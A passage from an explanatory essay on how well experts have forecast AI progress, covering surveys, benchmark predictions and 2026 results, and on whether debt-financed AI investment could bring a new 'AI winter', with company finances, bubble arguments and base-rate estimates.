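The results may also be biased because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field and perhaps to answer questions about it. The organisers of the 2023 survey checked response rates and found that they were similar across most groups, but this check did not cover the bias in who becomes an AI researcher.

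The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 round, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

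The experts' 2050 date leaves out the other 20%. Someone who held all of these median views would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. The panel was also forecasting when its members would agree, which could be some time after such a system existed. So the date does not show that experts have become more cautious since 2023. On a separate question about AI's effect on society by 2040, the same experts had raised their estimates over the previous nine months.

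The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. Its *Introducing LEAP* reported a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute revised the report after readers pointed out that the panellists had been forecasting how other panellists would vote.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

Researchers' shorter forecasts have a better record. The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code, and Levermore checked them in February 2023. By his count 10 were feasible, and the researchers had expected about 9. He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take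 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as soon (0.29).

Within this average, AI had done better than the researchers expected at text and code, and worse at games and robotics. They expected mathematics to take longest. The median researcher expected AI to take 35 years to win the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, and 50 years to devise and prove theorems fit for the best journals. Nine years after the survey, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems more famous than most in those journals, though people had posed the problems.

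Even one-year forecasts of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, could be much too low. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to rise from about 7% to 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%.

A tournament held in the second half of 2022 had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, some of them experts and some "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the scores that language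 models later achieved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters were more sceptical than the other group, and their forecasts were further off on all three benchmarks. But the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so these misses do not make the superforecasters bad forecasters in general. The three benchmarks are also not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores.

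By 2025, forecasters who followed AI closely had adjusted their expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts that 421 people gave in a survey around the start of that year.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
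| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these forecasts were good, and one of the misses was too optimistic about AI. Revenue was the biggest surprise. The starting figure was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from there, so even someone who knew the true figure and expected it to triple would have forecast too little, at $19 billion.

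The 421 forecasters had mostly heard of the survey through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They were unusually optimistic about AI, so their underestimate of revenue is more striking than it would be from sceptics. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better on the year's questions than those who expected it later.

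Humanity's Last Exam went from very hard to mostly solved in less than two years. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) explains that the exam's makers wrote it because models already scored over 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. They hoped it would be the last academic test of its kind. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, the best model scored 8%, and the makers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 74.2% in November 2026. The newer model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, the makers' guess was closer than a forecast that expert-level questions would stay hard for many years.

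Another forecast for the end of a year was nearly met before the forecasting round had closed. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began its round on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May, with the round still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

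The panel had also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Five mathematicians would decide most questions about whether AI's help counted, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported a median probability of 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. A more demanding question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035, though from just 17 people.

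On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Two months later, another of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was also proved with AI. One in ten events forecast at 10% should happen, so a single occurrence does not refute such a forecast, though it does result in a poor Brier score of 0.81. The experts had disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least even odds by 2030 and another quarter no more than 10%.

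Some recent forecasts were still too early. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. On any ordinary reading it was not, since people still did many things that AI systems could not. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, as Mitchell notes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. He was too early if human level means every task, but he came much closer than Simon or Good, and he made the forecast when few people took the subject seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast has another year to run.

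## What turns disappointment into a funding collapse

Disappointment with AI leads to a winter only if its funders respond by cutting their budgets. In 1966 and 1973 the damage was hard to avoid, because a few public bodies supplied nearly all the money and hardly anyone else was buying the results. AI in late 2026 earns a lot from users, so disappointment with the technology would probably do less harm. Disappointing profits could do much more harm, because companies have borrowed heavily and signed contracts that run for decades.

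### The conditions compared

The columns below cover fields of very different sizes: American machine translation in 1966, British AI in 1973, American AI in 1987, and the mostly American companies building AI models and data centres in 2026.

| Condition | 1966 | 1973 | 1987 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of funders | A few federal agencies | One main research council | DARPA and many companies | A handful of huge companies, plus their lenders and shareholders |
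| Income from users | Hardly any | Hardly any | Billions of dollars a year near the peak | Tens of billions of dollars a year for AI models, growing fast |
| Measurable results | Cost, speed and accuracy of translations | Few for general research | Savings at some firms, but not the cost of upkeep | Test scores and revenue, but less so the benefit to buyers |
| Special hardware | Little | Expensive American computers | Lisp machines, which ordinary workstations soon replaced | AI chips and data centres on an enormous scale |
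| Outside shocks | No major one | An oil crisis, but only after the Lighthill report | Federal budget cuts | A rise in long-term interest rates is the main threat |
| Gap between promise and result | Very large | Very large for general-purpose programs | Large for self-driving vehicles, smaller for XCON | Often small for capability, very large for revenue |

### Funders and customers

A field with one funder depends on one decision. If each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing, a field with a single funder has a 20% chance of losing its support. With five equal funders that decide independently, the chance that three or more withdraw is about 6%. But if all five react to the same news in the same way, the chance is 20% again.

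The funders of 2026 are not very independent of one another. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the new data centres, and they also do business with the same AI companies. The Week's *The AI bubble* cites an estimate by the Bank for International Settlements that more than half of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. The chip designer Nvidia invests in AI developers. Those developers rent computers from cloud providers, which buy Nvidia's chips. This circular financing, as critics call it, can make demand look stronger than it is, and when one company cuts its spending, the next loses income.

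Customers outside AI research make a funding collapse less likely when the field disappoints, because they will often keep paying for a program they find useful even if it never becomes generally intelligent. DEC kept using XCON because it was useful. Machine translation had few such customers in 1966.

Business demand for AI looked strong in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a survey of 180 technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Nearly three-quarters expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, and none planned a cut. But the survey ran from May to July, before technology shares fell that autumn, and some customers were already complaining about their bills. Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one who said some free models were as good "without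 the price tag".

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's amended securities filing of 2 November 2026 shows how strong this demand is and how much is being bet on it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

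The company had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its net loss of $23.29 billion is a poor guide to how much cash it was using, because most of the year's net loss came from revaluing notes that investors can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, such notes count as a larger debt, even though the company hasn't spent any more money.

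Anthropic had also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of this was due within twelve months and that the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The commitments extend through 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Spread evenly, they would come to about $47 billion a year. The first year's $70 billion is well above that, so much of the money is probably due long before 2045.

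Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter amounts to $68 billion a year, slightly less than its commitments for the next year. It could therefore survive a bad year on its savings, but it needs to keep growing. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters. Many of the computing contracts cannot be cancelled.

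The company usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so it cannot avoid this risk by waiting to see how much it needs. In the third quarter it had booked too little and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, which was a main cause of the operating loss. If it books too much, it has to pay for idle machines.

Some of Anthropic's income is also less secure than its growth suggests. The Week reports that almost half of Anthropic's revenue depends on Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and that many of its customers are start-ups that rely on investors' money. Some of the three large companies' payments come from their own customers, who use Anthropic's models through them, so not all of this income is circular. But if investors stopped funding start-ups, Anthropic would lose sales even if its models kept improving.

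OpenAI was in a weaker position. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was nearly $7 billion, and its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. It had signed large computing contracts on the assumption that its yearly revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Hardware and debt

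When researchers ask for special hardware, funders with general doubts about the field have to decide whether to spend a large sum on it. Edinburgh's request for a PDP-10 helped to force such a decision in 1973. Spending on hardware is now so large that it affects the whole American economy. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

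Until recently, these companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses produced. If the results disappointed them, they could build less the following year, and their own shareholders would take most of the loss. That protection has weakened. According to PYMNTS, the four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its own spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that combined free cash flow at Google, Meta and Amazon fell to minus $45.2 billion in the same quarter, from plus $36.4 billion a year before.

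Lenders are making up the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, describes how companies increasingly put data centres in separate legal entities, which borrow against the rent that a large technology firm has promised to pay. This raises more money but makes it harder to see who will lose money if demand falls.

He estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. If lenders supplied 80% of that (a made-up share), the owners would have put in $8.2 billion, and a 20% fall in the campus's value would wipe out their stake. Any further fall would put the lenders' money at risk. They might then refuse to finance other campuses, including ones with reliable tenants, so one failed project could reduce funding for companies whose own results had met expectations.

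### Measurement and outside shocks

Clear measurements can speed up a funding cut or help prevent one. ALPAC could compare the costs of machine and human translation, but Lighthill had no such measure for general AI research, so the SRC had to rely on opinions.

Large technology companies now publish their revenue and spending every three months, so investors usually learn of a disappointment long before a committee could report on it. This gives companies time to adjust, but investors can also react suddenly. In October 2026 Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had doubled, and its shares fell 12.3% in a day as investors worried about costs, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). The benefit to buyers of AI is much harder to measure than revenue. The Week cites a Bank of England estimate that companies adopting AI had become only 0.5% more productive over three years.

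Outside shocks can cut funding even when research is going well, as the American limits on military research did in 1969 and 1970. Debt also exposes the field to a rise in interest rates. The Week puts total AI-related borrowing in the United States at $850 billion. If borrowers had to refinance all of it at rates one percentage point higher, they would pay an extra $8.5 billion a year. The big technology companies could afford that, but many smaller firms that rent out AI computers could not. The publicly traded ones among these smaller firms owe about nine times their yearly revenue.

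### The case that AI is in a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices well beyond what the underlying assets can justify. One of the best recent arguments that AI is in a bubble is the investor Ruchir Sharma's, published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) summarises it in Chinese. Sharma thinks the technology is real and very important, but that the shares are overvalued, investors own too many of them, and companies are building too much and have borrowed too much to do it. He expects leases that companies don't report as debt to add about $3 trillion in obligations over the next ten years.

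Sharma also thinks that government deficits are supporting company profits and hiding the weakness. He thinks the bond market is the likely trigger for a crash. If investors demand higher interest on long-term loans, money becomes scarce and AI companies can no longer pay for their expansion. His point about deficits applies to American companies in general, so it is weak evidence about AI. His point about borrowing is much stronger, because the cash-flow figures published a few weeks later fit it well.

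Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American AI build-out to cost about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of national output a year. Railways, the next most expensive case, took 2.2% in the late 1800s, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. To earn the expected return, the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in yearly revenue by 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $100 billion, so revenue would have to grow roughly 80% a year from that base.

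Anthropic is growing much faster than the required pace, and OpenAI's latest quarter was close to it. The starting figure also leaves out every other AI company. So the growth rate is not absurd for 2027, but it is much harder to believe by 2032, when the industry would have to earn 37 times as much as the two companies do now. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that financial distress need not be imminent, and that strong demand could support the investment.

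Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that economists at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. Their index gave a 97% probability of a bubble in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. But the researchers found that financial journalists warn of bubbles far too often. An index built from their articles measures what journalists think more directly than whether AI companies will earn enough.

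### The case that it is not

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, make the most careful case that the spending could be rational. They reason that companies which risk bankruptcy if they are wrong must expect AI to become much more productive. A company that maximises profit keeps adding equipment until the last piece earns just enough to cover its cost. In their model, if the chance of later jumps in productivity stays the same, this means that

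new capital / old capital = new productivity / old productivity

If AI equipment became twice as productive, companies would want twice as much of it. Capital spending by the five largest firms rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter project $1,090 billion for 2027. They calculate that this spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That rise alone would add about 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030, and further jumps in productivity could add many more.

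This calculation shows that the spending does not require belief in a miracle, but not that the companies are right. It treats their spending as evidence of what they expect, and investors can all expect the same thing and be wrong. British railway investment reached 6.7% of national income in the 1840s, according to The Indian Express' *Could the AI bubble burst?* (2026), and many investors lost their money. The model also assumes that financing adjusts without difficulty, which leaves out the problem that worries Sharma and Van Nieuwerburgh.

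Share prices are ambiguous evidence of an AI bubble. John Higgins of Capital Economics told Fortune (2026) in March that, judged by valuation, the bubble in AI shares had arguably already burst, since prices had been falling relative to profits since about October 2025. But this is reassuring only if the profits last. The investment firm GMO (2026) had warned in January that investors were paying high prices for record profits, as they did in 1929 and 2000. Chip makers' profits are especially exposed because they come from the AI spending that is in question.

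The evidence suggests that some of this investment will fail to pay for itself, but it is much less clear that spending will collapse. By early December, Nvidia's shares had fallen 38% from their peak and Oracle's 70%, but the largest companies were still spending at record rates. In a November survey of fund managers that PYMNTS cites, 52% expected at least one of these companies to announce a cut within six months, though one such announcement would not amount to a winter.

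### Investment can fall while capability rises

A fall in investment and a stall in capability have each happened without the other. Speech recognition and neural networks improved after the expert-systems market failed. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the fibre-optic cables that companies had laid during the boom went on to make internet services cheaper. About 90% of the railways built during the British bubble remained in use.

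AI data centres would lose value faster than railways. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which newer chips can make obsolete within years, while the buildings and power supply last longer. After a crash, existing chips would probably be cheap to rent. That would help people who run current models or do small experiments, but companies would find it harder to pay for the largest new training runs, so progress might slow without stopping.

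Spending can also continue while progress stalls, as the US Air Force's spending on machine translation did in the early 1960s. In 2026, long contracts would sustain some spending even if new models stopped improving, and customers could keep using the models they had.

Progress in AI can even reduce investment in it. Most customers do not need the most capable model, and if a cheap or free one becomes good enough for their work, they may stop paying for an expensive one. Investors in the leading AI companies could then lose a great deal of money. Lisp machines lost customers this way in the 1980s, when cheaper, ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them.

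### A base rate from very few winters

A forecaster could ignore all these conditions and simply count past winters. As an illustration, take the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 and let n be the number of winters that began in that time. A common way to estimate the yearly rate from a few events is

rate = (n + 0.5) / 70

The added half keeps the estimate above zero when nothing has happened yet. If winters start at random and the rate never changes, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

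P = 1 − e^(−10 × rate)

With one past winter, the rate is 1.5/70, or about 0.021 a year, and P is about 19%. The last column gives the range that contains the true ten-year chance with 90% probability, under the same assumptions.

| Past winters counted | Rate per year | Chance of another within ten years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.021 | 19% | 2% to 43% |
| Two | 0.036 | 30% | 8% to 55% |
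| Three | 0.050 | 39% | 14% to 63% |

The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many AI winters are counted, which historians dispute. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, accepts only the winter that began in the late 1980s, which gives 19%. Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the Lighthill report. Counting that as a second winter for the whole field gives 30%, and counting the end of American machine translation as a third gives 39%. For AI as a whole, one is the best-supported count, because the other two cases each affected one country or one part of the field.

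The length of a winter also affects the estimate, because a new winter cannot start while an old one is still going on. If the slump after 1987 lasted two decades, as Haigh thinks, a winter could have started in only about 50 of the 70 years. One past winter then gives a rate of 1.5/50 a year, or about a 26% chance of a new winter within ten years.

These choices matter so much because there are few cases. The ranges in the table are wide and overlap heavily, so the count does not show whether the risk is small or substantial. The ranges should be even wider, because they assume that the risk was the same in 1966 as in 2026. No earlier period combined income from users and debts as large as today's. Someone who accepts Haigh's count but thinks the debts matter more than the income could reasonably put the chance at 30% instead of 19%, and the historical record would not prove them wrong.
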